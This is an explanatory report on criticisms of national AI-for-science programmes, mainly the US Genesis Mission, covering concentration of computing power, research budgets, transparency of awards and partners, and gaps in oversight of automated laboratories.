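# Criticisms of national AI-for-science programmes: concentrated computing, transparency, dual-use risk and the oversight of fast automated research

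## What national AI-for-science programmes are and how their workflows run

An AI-for-science programme is a government programme that funds and coordinates the use of artificial intelligence (AI) across many fields of research. It connects supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories to speed up research. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China each run one in some form. The largest programme with good public documentation is the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) has led since November 2025.

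A few terms recur in debates about these programmes. Compute is the processing capacity that AI models and simulations need, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large clusters. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or ordering an experiment, to reach a goal. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. In silico research is done entirely by computation. Programme managers are the officials who select projects, allocate resources and set the conditions of awards.

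### The founding order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directs DOE to build a single AI platform around the federal government's scientific datasets, to train foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) on those datasets, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A White House fact sheet from the same month, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, the results of one experiment feed directly into the choice of the next.

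The order gave DOE 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, in fields that had to include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. DOE had 90 days to identify the computing resources it could use, 120 days to pick the first data and models, and 240 days to review which federal laboratories could run AI-directed experiments with robots. By day 270, in August 2026, it had to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

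Two offices share leadership of the Genesis Mission. The Secretary of Energy carries out the mission within DOE, while the president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, heads the mission in practice. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinates the agencies. Official accounts differ slightly on who leads. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the mission as "led by the White House", and four months later DOE described itself as the leader.

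An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot appropriate money or give an agency new legal powers, which only Congress can do. The Genesis Mission order is to be carried out "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, read the order's early tasks as mostly planning and coordination with resources that DOE already had. Those resources probably included $150 million that Congress approved earlier in 2025 for "transformational" AI models. They also pointed out that the order gives specific tasks only to DOE, which makes the part about other agencies "more aspirational".

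Gil told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that the mission will last only if Congress appropriates more for research and passes a bipartisan law to codify it. Congress had done neither by late November 2026. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that DOE was still running on the previous year's funding levels. Until Congress passes such a law, a later president can revoke the order.

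### Challenges, projects and goals

The Department of Energy (DOE) published its first 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). They cover fields including fusion energy, the power grid, particle accelerators and microchips, and several concern nuclear weapons. Some have numerical targets. In DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the targets for nuclear power are to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, and the target for the grid is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster. By July, other agencies had added problems such as childhood cancer, veterans' health and the analysis of NASA's archives, bringing the total to 33.

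Money reaches researchers mainly through competitions. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) offered $293 million under one call, and its slide presentation for applicants describes two kinds of award. A Phase I award pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to demonstrate one research workflow that uses AI. A Phase II award pays a larger team $6 million to $15 million over three years. More than 5,000 submissions arrived within six weeks. DOE announced 278 projects in July and completed the first-year group in October with a further round that included 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

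The Genesis Mission's first-year total was 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop reported that around 15 agencies were participating, with commitments of more than $5 billion, while DOE counted 20 agencies a day later. The White House called the $5 billion "Federal commitments" and listed datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions, alongside awards and funding calls, so the figure is not a single pot of new cash. The mission also has a consortium of companies, universities and other outside partners, which grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November, according to Gil. Industry has promised computing time and access to models.

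The goal that officials repeat most often comes from the Department of Energy's launch announcement, in which the department promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The order does not include this goal. In November 2026, Gil told an audience that the United States spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that the mission should double what that money yields, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In its July announcement, the White House referred instead to doubling research *output*, which is an easier target because a country can raise output by spending more. Productivity means output for a given amount of money or labour, and it is not obvious how to measure it for science as a whole.

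DOE's documents from autumn 2026 replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which is a change of vocabulary. The anniversary fact sheet uses the new term to describe the aims of the 2025 order, although the order itself uses only "AI".

### The shared platform and who may use it

Everything in the mission is supposed to run on the American Science and Security Platform. The order lists its parts: supercomputers and secure cloud services, AI agents and analysis tools, simulation models, foundation models for particular sciences, datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the platform as one coordinated scientific instrument.

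Researchers use the platform through the American Science Cloud, software that links DOE's computing centres, laboratories and commercial cloud providers. It verifies users' identities, controls what they can access and tracks their machine time. The underlying hardware consists of the national laboratories' supercomputers and newer machines that DOE is building with companies: Lux with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. Lux came online in 2026.

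The order requires the Secretary of Energy to set procedures for the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users, and to hold outside collaborators to rules on classification, privacy and export control. It leaves DOE to decide how widely to admit scientists. In December 2025, Sokhansanj and Arnold asked whether the platform would serve science broadly or only fields with a national-security priority. In March 2026, a group of DOE experts was still working on the vetting plan.

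The UK, which published its AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, divides ownership and access differently. British researchers rely on the AI Research Resource, a pool of publicly funded supercomputers whose first two machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, are at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. The universities run the machines, but researchers apply for time largely through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, which, unlike DOE, has no role in building nuclear weapons.

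The European Commission published its European Strategy for AI in Science in October 2025, along with plans for a pilot called RAISE that pools computing, data and researchers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU runs with participating countries and private partners, wholly or partly owns Europe's largest public supercomputers. National computing centres host the machines. The Joint Undertaking allocates the EU's share of computing time through open calls, and the participating countries allocate the rest, so no single ministry controls access.

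China's arrangement is less centralised. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 put science first among areas for AI adoption and leave much of the execution to ministries and provinces. Local governments, universities and research institutes run the national supercomputing centres, and each centre appears to manage most of its own users. This comparison is the least certain of the three because Chinese authorities publish less about how they allocate computing time.

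### One workflow, step by step

A high-speed workflow is a research cycle in which AI proposes, runs and interprets experiments or simulations with few human decisions between steps. DOE's first challenge list gives a fairly detailed example for nuclear weapons materials, and a civilian search for a better battery material would follow much the same course. The example is a plan for a system that laboratories have not fully built, so it indicates where officials want people to make decisions, but daily practice in a given laboratory may differ.

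| Step | Work of software and robots | Decision that the plan leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Question | None | DOE chooses the challenge, and the research team sets the goal |
| Proposed experiments | Simulations on supercomputers screen candidate materials, and AI agents invent new processing methods | None mentioned |
| Run | Software directs robotic laboratories, while sensors watch for anomalies so that the system can correct them during the process | None mentioned |
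| Analysis | Results return to the simulation models and refine them | None mentioned |
| Next round | The refined models guide the next set of candidates | Scientists review the best options |
| Qualification | Software assembles the evidence that a material is fit for use | Approval, coordinated across sites |

People choose the question at the start of this cycle and judge the results at the end. In between, AI agents invent and test methods for purifying plutonium and "deliver only the best options to scientists for review", according to the Department of Energy, which expects this to cut months of development to days. Part of the time saved comes from scientists reviewing fewer results. If the agents try 500 methods and pass on five, the reviewers will not learn of a dangerous or badly run test among the other 495 unless someone has set up the software to report it.

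Some workflows run entirely on computers, without robots. GridFM 2.0, a project under Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours, so many that a person could read only summaries of them.

DOE's plans also differ in how much they involve people. The nuclear power challenge calls for "human-in-the-loop workflows", in which a person takes part as the system runs, and the challenge on nuclear emergencies calls for human approvals that an auditor can check afterwards. The challenge on autonomous laboratories mentions neither. It lists the "traditional, human-driven experimental process" among the bottlenecks in discovery and proposes to automate "at least some parts" of the work. The slides for applicants went further and described self-driving laboratories that automate the entire path from hypothesis to discovery. The expanded list of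 July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, kept the text on autonomous laboratories nearly unchanged and added work in biology, including screening common chemicals for their effects on the body.

The funding rules include one firm human decision. About six months into a Phase I project, DOE makes a "go/no go" decision on whether the team may compete for a larger award. This decision is a check on the project, but it happens far too rarely to be a check on experiments. A team whose workflow takes three days per round would have finished about 60 rounds by then. Hold points give finer control. At a hold point, an automated workflow stops until a named person approves its continuation. A programme manager can write hold points into the conditions of an award, but they would somewhat slow the research that the programme is meant to speed up.

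### Four criticisms and two kinds of gap

Critics argue that these programmes concentrate compute and research money in a few institutions and companies, which then have disproportionate influence over which science gets done. They also say that governments disclose too little for legislators and the public to judge who receives resources, on what terms and with what results. Another concern is that a shared platform could make it easier for more people to carry out dual-use research, which serves a legitimate purpose but yields results or tools that could also cause harm. Finally, critics argue that automated research may run faster than anyone can supervise it.

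The criticisms about dual-use research and pace both describe gaps in oversight. One kind, a coverage gap, exists where no rule or reviewer has authority over the activity. For example, Sokhansanj and Arnold observed that federal rules clearly reach federally funded research, but that companies and universities may build similar platforms, with models, data and robots, "entirely outside federal oversight". They were less sure whether those rules reach private scientists who take a federal model or dataset and do the laboratory work independently.

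A capacity gap exists when a reviewer has authority over the work but cannot keep up with it. If a biosafety committee at a national laboratory can examine ten experimental plans a month and a new self-driving laboratory produces ten a day, most plans will either wait or go ahead without proper review.

More staff, better screening software or a hold point can narrow a capacity gap, and a programme manager can arrange all of these through an award. None of them helps where nobody has authority over the work. Funding conditions can extend some control to outside partners who want federal money or machine time, but establishing authority over a company that needs neither requires a new rule, and often an act of Congress.

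## Concentration of computing power and research money

The US Department of Energy has less power over the companies that supply its machines than over the researchers it funds, because its Genesis Mission needs the companies' chips, models and capital. Critics argue that this dependence lets a few companies shape public science, and that the mission takes money away from other research.

Critics use "concentration" to describe several problems. A few companies may own most of the computing power, and a few officials or companies may decide which projects get to use it. Companies may profit from results that taxpayers helped to pay for. Some fields may lose money as budgets move towards AI.

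Private ownership of computing power does not always mean private control, because a university can rent a company's chips and use them for any research it likes. Public ownership does not guarantee access either. For example, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in the United States, and the government uses it to develop and maintain nuclear weapons, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

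The argument about corporate influence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leading research now needs large amounts of compute.
2. A few companies own most of that compute.
3. National AI-for-science programmes depend on those companies.
4. Therefore, those companies gain influence over which questions scientists study.

The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that a supplier can use a customer's dependence to influence the customer's research. A laboratory may depend entirely on its electricity company without the company influencing its experiments.

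### How much compute research needs

Officials themselves argue that computing power matters. In February 2026 Darío Gil, who heads the Genesis Mission, predicted that AI could speed up research a hundredfold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), this would require access to the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies.

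The need for computing power is clearest in training large models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Academics can rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive, so many work with smaller models.

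Smaller models are enough for some research. A team that adapts an existing model to one type of microscope image might need 100 chips for three weeks, or about 50,000 chip-hours. The premise holds for the foundation models that DOE wants to build and for very large simulations, but not for all the research that the mission funds.

### Who owns the machines

Pilz and colleagues compiled the most detailed public dataset on who owns AI supercomputers, covering about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the total computing performance rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the remainder had mixed ownership.

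Companies pulled ahead because they spent more. The performance of their leading machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public machines. In March 2025 the largest known system was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest public system, had 22% of Colossus's performance and cost about $600 million.

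The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The shift to private ownership is much less uncertain, because Pilz and colleagues found it throughout their data. They think they may have underestimated it, since companies publish less about their machines than governments do.

The evidence more strongly supports the claim that companies own most AI compute than the claim that a few companies own most of it. The data cover individual companies unevenly, with about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so the researchers decided against comparing them. They cite an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the global cloud market in 2019, but that figure is old and covers cloud services in general.

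Defenders of the programmes can reply that public laboratories own many of the world's leading supercomputers. In the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, the top five machines were all at publicly run centres. China's LineShine came first, followed by three DOE machines and Europe's JUPITER Booster, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

However, this ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and cloud companies have little reason to do so. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, which simulations need for precision, while AI models mostly run on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. For example, Lux, the first new machine that DOE added for the Genesis Mission, has a peak speed of 317 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) with 64-bit numbers and about 20,000 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, according to OLCF,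 the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that runs it. Experts told Reuters in June 2026 that LineShine's first place did not make it the fastest computer for AI, and it came fourth on a test closer to AI work.

Public laboratories are strong in simulation, which generates much of the data used to train scientific AI models. They have much less capacity to train the largest models, and in that area the critics' premise about ownership is well supported.

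### What the mission gets from companies

FedScoop reported in November 2026 that industry partners had promised the Genesis Mission a combined $2.5 billion in compute, access to models, tokens and other support. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The pledges equal about half of the more than $5 billion in federal commitments that the White House announced in July.

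The comparison is rough because neither total is a sum of cash. A company that values its tokens at list price can pledge far more than it spends. Researchers also cannot use tokens to pay a technician or buy a microscope, and tokens are most useful for research that already suits the donor's models.

Lux, in which the Department of Energy (DOE) and the chipmaker AMD both invested, is the clearest example of how the department and a company divide the use of a supercomputer. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) put the total public and private investment in Lux and a later machine, Discovery, at more than $1 billion. It described Discovery as the product of a competitive procurement and Lux as the first example of a new model with "shared computing power".

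Under the main access terms published by OLCF, half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paying users from the public and private sectors and for AMD, which uses it for development and testing and offers part of it to new partners. Buyers must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours every six months. Each node has eight chips, so this is 1.4 million chip-hours, or 28 times what the microscope project above would need.

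OLCF runs the whole machine for DOE, so its operation remains under public control. Allocation is more divided, because the mission uses half of the machine and AMD can bring in users for part of the other half.

AMD also benefits by testing its products on a machine that taxpayers helped to finance. Its customers benefit because DOE's general rules for shared facilities usually let users who pay the full cost keep their results private, while users who get free time are expected to publish. OLCF's published terms do not mention any DOE share in the profits from paid research, but the contract may contain further terms.

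Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, plans to rely on private money even more. Its partnership with Nvidia and Oracle is to provide two computers, Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips and Equinox with 10,000, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Argonne describes both machines on its Genesis Mission page as "still in early stages of development".

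In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build and use a national computing centre on the scale of 100,000 chips. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months. Nvidia had already agreed to be an anchor partner. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reported that Argonne wanted to hear from organisations that might sponsor the centre or reserve capacity in it. Argonne also asked how a consortium of universities and medical centres could get access. Argonne was still consulting possible partners, so the terms could change.

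Supporters of these arrangements say companies add capacity that the government lacks. Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026, a little over a year after DOE announced it, although DOE had hoped to deploy it early in 2026. Discovery, a much more powerful machine that DOE is buying in the traditional way, is due in 2028. Researchers may well prefer having half of Lux now to waiting two more years for a new machine.

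This is a good reason for DOE to accept private investment, but it confirms that DOE depends on its partners. The $6 billion that Argonne wants from investors is five times what DOE requested for its entire AI and quantum office in 2027. Because DOE cannot pay for such a centre itself, it has less room to reject its partners' terms.

### Whether dependence gives companies influence

The evidence that suppliers choose research topics is weak. DOE wrote the mission's first challenges and selects the winners of its competitions. The published terms for Lux give AMD no vote on how the mission uses its half of the machine. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* listed three Genesis projects with time on Lux, which design fusion plants, model new materials and forecast river flow. These topics look more like DOE's priorities than a chipmaker's.

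Companies can gain influence more easily through the tools scientists use. If a team receives free tokens for one company's model, it will probably build its software around that model. When the free tokens run out, the team must either pay the company for more or redo part of its work. The same can happen with chips, because code tuned for AMD's chips may run slowly on Nvidia's until someone adapts it.

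The tools available to researchers can, over time, affect which topics they study. Free compute cuts costs more for projects with plenty of digital data than for those that depend on fieldwork, and researchers tend to notice which proposals are easier to fund. This concern is plausible, but establishing it would take several years of award data. For now, the argument supports the conclusion that suppliers influence methods, costs and timing and might come to influence topics, which is narrower than what many critics conclude.

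### The dispute over research budgets

Critics have a separate complaint about public money, which would apply even if DOE owned all the computing hardware. In its request for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the White House proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science at universities, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported the cut as 55%.

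APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) listed proposed cuts to other science agencies: 47% for NASA's science directorate, 28% for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 13% for DOE's Office of Science and 10% for the National Institutes of Health.

Asad Ramzanali, a science policy official in the Biden administration, told Liu that DOE's $293 million call was welcome but could not replace the NSF. He argued that the two agencies play different roles and that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists. The NSF replied that its work and DOE's complement each other and that the agencies coordinate.

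Congress often rejects such proposals. The White House also asked for a cut of more than 50% to the NSF for 2026 (Zhang, 2025, *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding*). In January 2026 the House passed a bipartisan package that rejected the deep cuts (Zhang, 2026), and the NSF received about $8.8 billion. The 55% figure therefore reflects what the administration wants, but it is a poor forecast of the NSF's actual funding.

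Researchers may not get appropriated money on time. In 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, according to Scientific American. APS News reported that the NSF was behind its pace in 2025, when the government cancelled thousands of grants.

The NSF has also committed its own money to the Genesis Mission. GovCon Wire listed $380 million for 20 automated laboratories, more than $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets. If Congress halved the agency's budget and the NSF kept these commitments in full, its other programmes would lose more than half of their funding. The administration favours such a shift. A report that Kratsios released in July called for moving federal money from universities to AI-powered research systems and individual scientists, according to The Next Web's *White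 House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

Within DOE, the dispute is about whether Genesis took money from existing research. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reported in April that about 10% of existing research budgets in the $8.4 billion Office of Science would go to Genesis. Grant applicants would therefore face stiffer competition. The newsletter also reported that large scientific facilities were taking a growing share of the office's budget, so Genesis is probably not the only reason some programmes made fewer grants.

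In his November 2026 interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The available accounts of where the money came from do not fully settle whether it was. DOE attributed its first $320 million in awards to the 2025 tax law and "other DOE appropriations", according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the money for those awards and the later challenge call came from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds that national laboratories can spend at their discretion.

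That finding makes it likely that other DOE research lost funding, but the word "diversion" doesn't tell us how much any field lost. If a fusion scientist loses an ordinary grant and wins a Genesis award for fusion, the field has kept its money and only the method has changed, but if the award goes to a grid project instead, fusion research has lost that money. DOE could show most of these shifts by publishing the value of new and renewed grants in each field before and after the mission began, with Genesis awards listed separately.

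Congress has been more cautious about the mission than the White House. The Department of Energy (DOE) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in a November 2025 reorganisation, according to McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* then requested $1.2 billion for the office, which had previously received no funding of its own. The money would help acquire and operate AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge and support partnerships with companies.

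FedScoop reported in April that the same budget would cut the Office of Science's funding by 13%, to $7.1 billion. The cut of more than $1 billion is nearly as large as the request for the new office. Some of the remaining money would also support Genesis.

Both chambers of Congress rejected DOE's $1.2 billion request for the office, according to FedScoop. The office still exists. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would limit Genesis-related work across three DOE offices to about $467.8 million, less than two-fifths of what DOE requested for the one office.

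Congress had not settled the final figure by late November 2026. DOE was operating under a stopgap law due to expire at midnight on 11 December, and lawmakers had less than two weeks after their return to agree on a budget. A low figure would ease the pressure on other fields only if Congress gave them the difference. It would also make DOE more dependent on private partners for compute, so a budget win for critics of concentration could strengthen those companies' position.

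### Rules for allocating machine time

European rules limit commercial use more tightly than the terms for Lux do. The 2021 regulation that governs the EuroHPC supercomputers ties the EU's share of time on a machine to its share of the cost, up to half. Publicly funded researchers generally use this time for free. Companies pay to use it for commercial work, and they can take no more than 20% of the EU's time on each machine. The 20% cap does not apply to participating countries' time, which is governed by their own rules.

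In the UK, the national research funder publishes calls that set out who can apply for time on the AI Research Resource and how much they can request. In January 2025, the government also accepted a recommendation to appoint programme directors with considerable freedom to give large blocks of time to national priorities. This could be faster than expert review of every application, but it would also give a few officials more control over allocation, a form of concentration that public ownership does not prevent.

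A programme manager in the United States cannot rewrite the contract for an existing machine, but can influence how the public share is used and what future contracts contain. The simplest tool is an open call, which lets a team compete for machine time without already knowing the laboratory or the supplier. But DOE's March 2026 call gave applicants six weeks, which favours institutions that already have partners and grant-writing staff. A smaller call that accepts applications all year would suit newcomers better, but reviewers would have to be available throughout.

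Being able to move work from one supplier to another protects teams from later price rises. The Genesis Mission already uses AMD chips at Oak Ridge and Nvidia chips at Argonne, so a manager could require each large project to complete a test run on both. Teams could store data and trained models in formats that any supplier's software can read. Those that rely on a commercial AI model could repeat a fixed set of tasks on a competitor's model once a year. These measures take staff time, and some code will run more slowly if it has to work on different suppliers' hardware. For a nine-month project, a single test run is probably enough.

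Reserving a share of computing time protects researchers who would otherwise lose out to larger users. For example, a national centre with 10,000 chips running all year could provide 87.6 million chip-hours. Reserving 20% for small university teams would give them 17.52 million chip-hours, enough for about 350 projects of 50,000 chip-hours each. By comparison, the Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first year.

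The real number would be lower because machines need maintenance and some chips run background services. Lux has just over 500 nodes, which could in theory provide about 4.4 million node-hours a year. OLCF offers 3.5 million, or about 80% of that. At that rate, the reserved share in the example would support about 280 projects.

The size of each project matters even more. A team that trains a model on 2,000 chips for 30 days uses 1.44 million chip-hours, so the full 17.52 million would cover only 12 such teams. To help small teams, a manager has to cap the size of each award as well as reserve the time. The rules should also return unused hours to the general pool, perhaps every three months, so that chips do not sit idle while other researchers wait.

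If the centre publishes the hours that each project requested, received and used, along with its field and institution, outsiders can check whether the 20% reserve went to 280 small teams or to a dozen large ones. They can also see how much time the supplier and its customers took.

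## What the public and legislators can find out

To judge an AI-for-science programme as a whole, outsiders need records of machine time, but they also need to know who does what work, who funds it, whose models and data it uses, and who reviews it. A programme has transparency of operations if outsiders can learn these facts.

Scientific openness does not guarantee transparency. A team can publish all its results without disclosing that a company's AI model chose the experiments, and the company can explain how the model works without revealing who paid for the project. Transparency also differs from accountability, which is the power to act on what is known. A congressional committee that learns a project is wasteful can cut the project's budget, while a resident beside the laboratory may know the same facts and have no way to change anything.

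The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Outsiders can judge a public programme only if they know who receives its resources, on what terms, and who reviews the work.
2. The Genesis Mission announces projects and totals but leaves out many of these facts.
3. As AI takes over more of the work, more of the evidence will sit in classified datasets, company software and model outputs that the public cannot see.
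4. Therefore, legislators and the public cannot judge the mission properly, and doing so will become harder.

The third premise is a forecast, but anyone can test the second against what DOE and its laboratories have published.

### The Livermore projects

In July 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced that it would lead 10 Phase I projects in the Genesis Mission and join 19 led by other institutions. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors the laboratory, objected that Livermore had not disclosed how much each project would receive, which facilities it would use or whether it needed new construction. The group also wanted to know about energy, water, hazardous materials and waste. It called on DOE and Livermore to publish all this before the projects went ahead, name the companies involved and disclose any links to classified or nuclear weapons programmes.

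The group pays close attention to Livermore because, by its count, about 89% of the budget requested for the laboratory in 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. It concludes that the laboratory's AI work is mostly weapons-related too. However, a laboratory's overall budget is weak evidence about the purpose of any one project. The group's better argument is that even basic science can strengthen the staff, facilities and computers that weapons work relies on.

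The complaint about funding is only partly right, because outsiders know the scale of the spending, if not the exact amounts. At $500,000 to $750,000 per Phase I award, the 10 projects that Livermore leads should cost $5 million to $7.5 million in total. USAspending, the government's public spending database, publishes the value of federal grants to universities. National laboratories usually receive project money through their operating contracts, which makes their individual projects harder to trace.

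DOE has also named the companies in some of the projects. *The Genesis Mission* (DOE Office of Science, 2026) lists 58 projects in biological and environmental research, with each project's title, lead scientist and partners. Livermore leads at least two, STITCH and BIND, neither of which looks like a weapons project. STITCH models clouds and turbulence, and Nvidia is a partner. BIND designs proteins for recovering critical minerals, and its partners are two national laboratories and two universities.

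The entry for STITCH does not describe what Nvidia contributes. If the company supplies the AI model, someone independent should check the model's output. The document also lists the names and email addresses of 10 programme managers but does not match them to projects, so a reader with a question about STITCH would have to guess whom to ask.

Other laboratories have published similar information. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) gives the lead institution and lead scientist for each of 37 projects. Berkeley Lab listed 39 projects in which it is a partner, "pending final funding agreements". When DOE announced the first selections in July, MeriTalk reported that the department had released a list of projects but "little additional information", and that several laboratories and universities had made their own announcements.

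An outsider who wants the full picture therefore has to combine many lists. Adding up the laboratories' totals would count joint projects more than once, such as BIND, which involves Livermore, Brookhaven and Los Alamos and would count three times.

The Livermore case supports the critics most strongly on facilities, environmental effects and links to weapons work, which a budget range or a list of partners cannot explain. The public can find out more about money and companies than the criticism of Livermore's announcement suggests, but only by searching other sources.

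### Totals that do not add up

Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, they are the largest group among the 342 participating institutions, with 157 compared with 142 universities.

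The announcement gave the value of only one project, a three-year, $60 million investment in nuclear energy. It did not explain why this amount is four times the maximum for a Phase II award.

In October, the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). With the 278 from July, that makes 296 projects, one fewer than the department's total of 297 for the year.

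The money is harder to reconcile than the number of projects. If every project other than the nuclear one and the 12 Phase II projects received only the minimum of $500,000, those 283 smaller awards would cost about $142 million and bring the total to about $360 million, more than the $293 million DOE's call offered. The department may have added money or counted on future budgets, but the published totals do not show which.

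Even specialists have confused the figures. Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reported that the 278 awards would share "up to $5 billion". That would be about $18 million each, far above the maximum for a Phase I award. The confusion probably comes from the White House's figure of more than $5 billion for all the participating agencies.

The Defense Department may account for a large part of that figure. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027. If the $5 billion includes both amounts, the department's share is about 30%. Readers who think of Genesis as a DOE research programme could easily miss this.

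### The annual report

The founding order requires the Secretary of Energy to report on the mission every year. As published in the Federal Register, it lists six topics:

- the platform's status and capabilities
- progress in connecting laboratories and other research partners
- users, including students, and their training
- research results
- the scope and outcomes of partnerships with companies
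- any new powers or support that the mission needs

The secretary's first report was due by 24 November 2026. It goes to the president through his science adviser and the director of the White House budget office. The order does not require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress.

DOE published a fact sheet for the mission's first anniversary. This is weaker disclosure than a report on fixed topics, because the department can choose what the fact sheet covers each year and leave out whatever went badly.

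Publishing the annual report would help but would leave some gaps, because its six topics do not include failed projects, accidents, conflicts of interest or the cost of each project. All the officials who handle the report before it reaches the president, except the budget director, also help to lead the mission.

Congress could change these rules with a law requiring DOE to publish the report, add the missing topics and have an independent auditor check the figures. Everglade's *The Genesis Mission* reports that Senators Mike Lee and Mark Warner discussed putting Genesis into law, and the need for lasting oversight of AI agents, at the mission's summit in July.

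### Partner agreements and conflicts of interest

The Department of Energy (DOE) has been fairly open about who its partners are but much less open about the terms. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the signatories of memorandums of understanding, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate. The more important terms, such as who owns a discovery or may reuse a dataset, normally appear in later agreements. The founding order requires DOE to set clear policies on these questions and to structure partnerships to "maximize public benefit".

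By June 2026 the Department of Energy listed 66 partners. Anthropic was the only one of the original 24 missing from the list, and the department gave no reason on the page. A month later, the Department of Energy (2026) counted 41 companies, nonprofit organisations and philanthropies in the mission's consortium. Being a partner is therefore apparently different from being a consortium member, but the department did not explain in either list what each status requires. It also published only the total support that members had promised, without amounts for each company.

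The consortium creates opportunities for conflicts of interest because its working groups are "member-driven", as the Department of Energy (DOE) puts it. According to FedScoop, the groups' subjects include AI model validation and standards for data governance and compliance. A company that sells a model could help decide how DOE tests models, and would have a reason to favour tests on which its own product does well.

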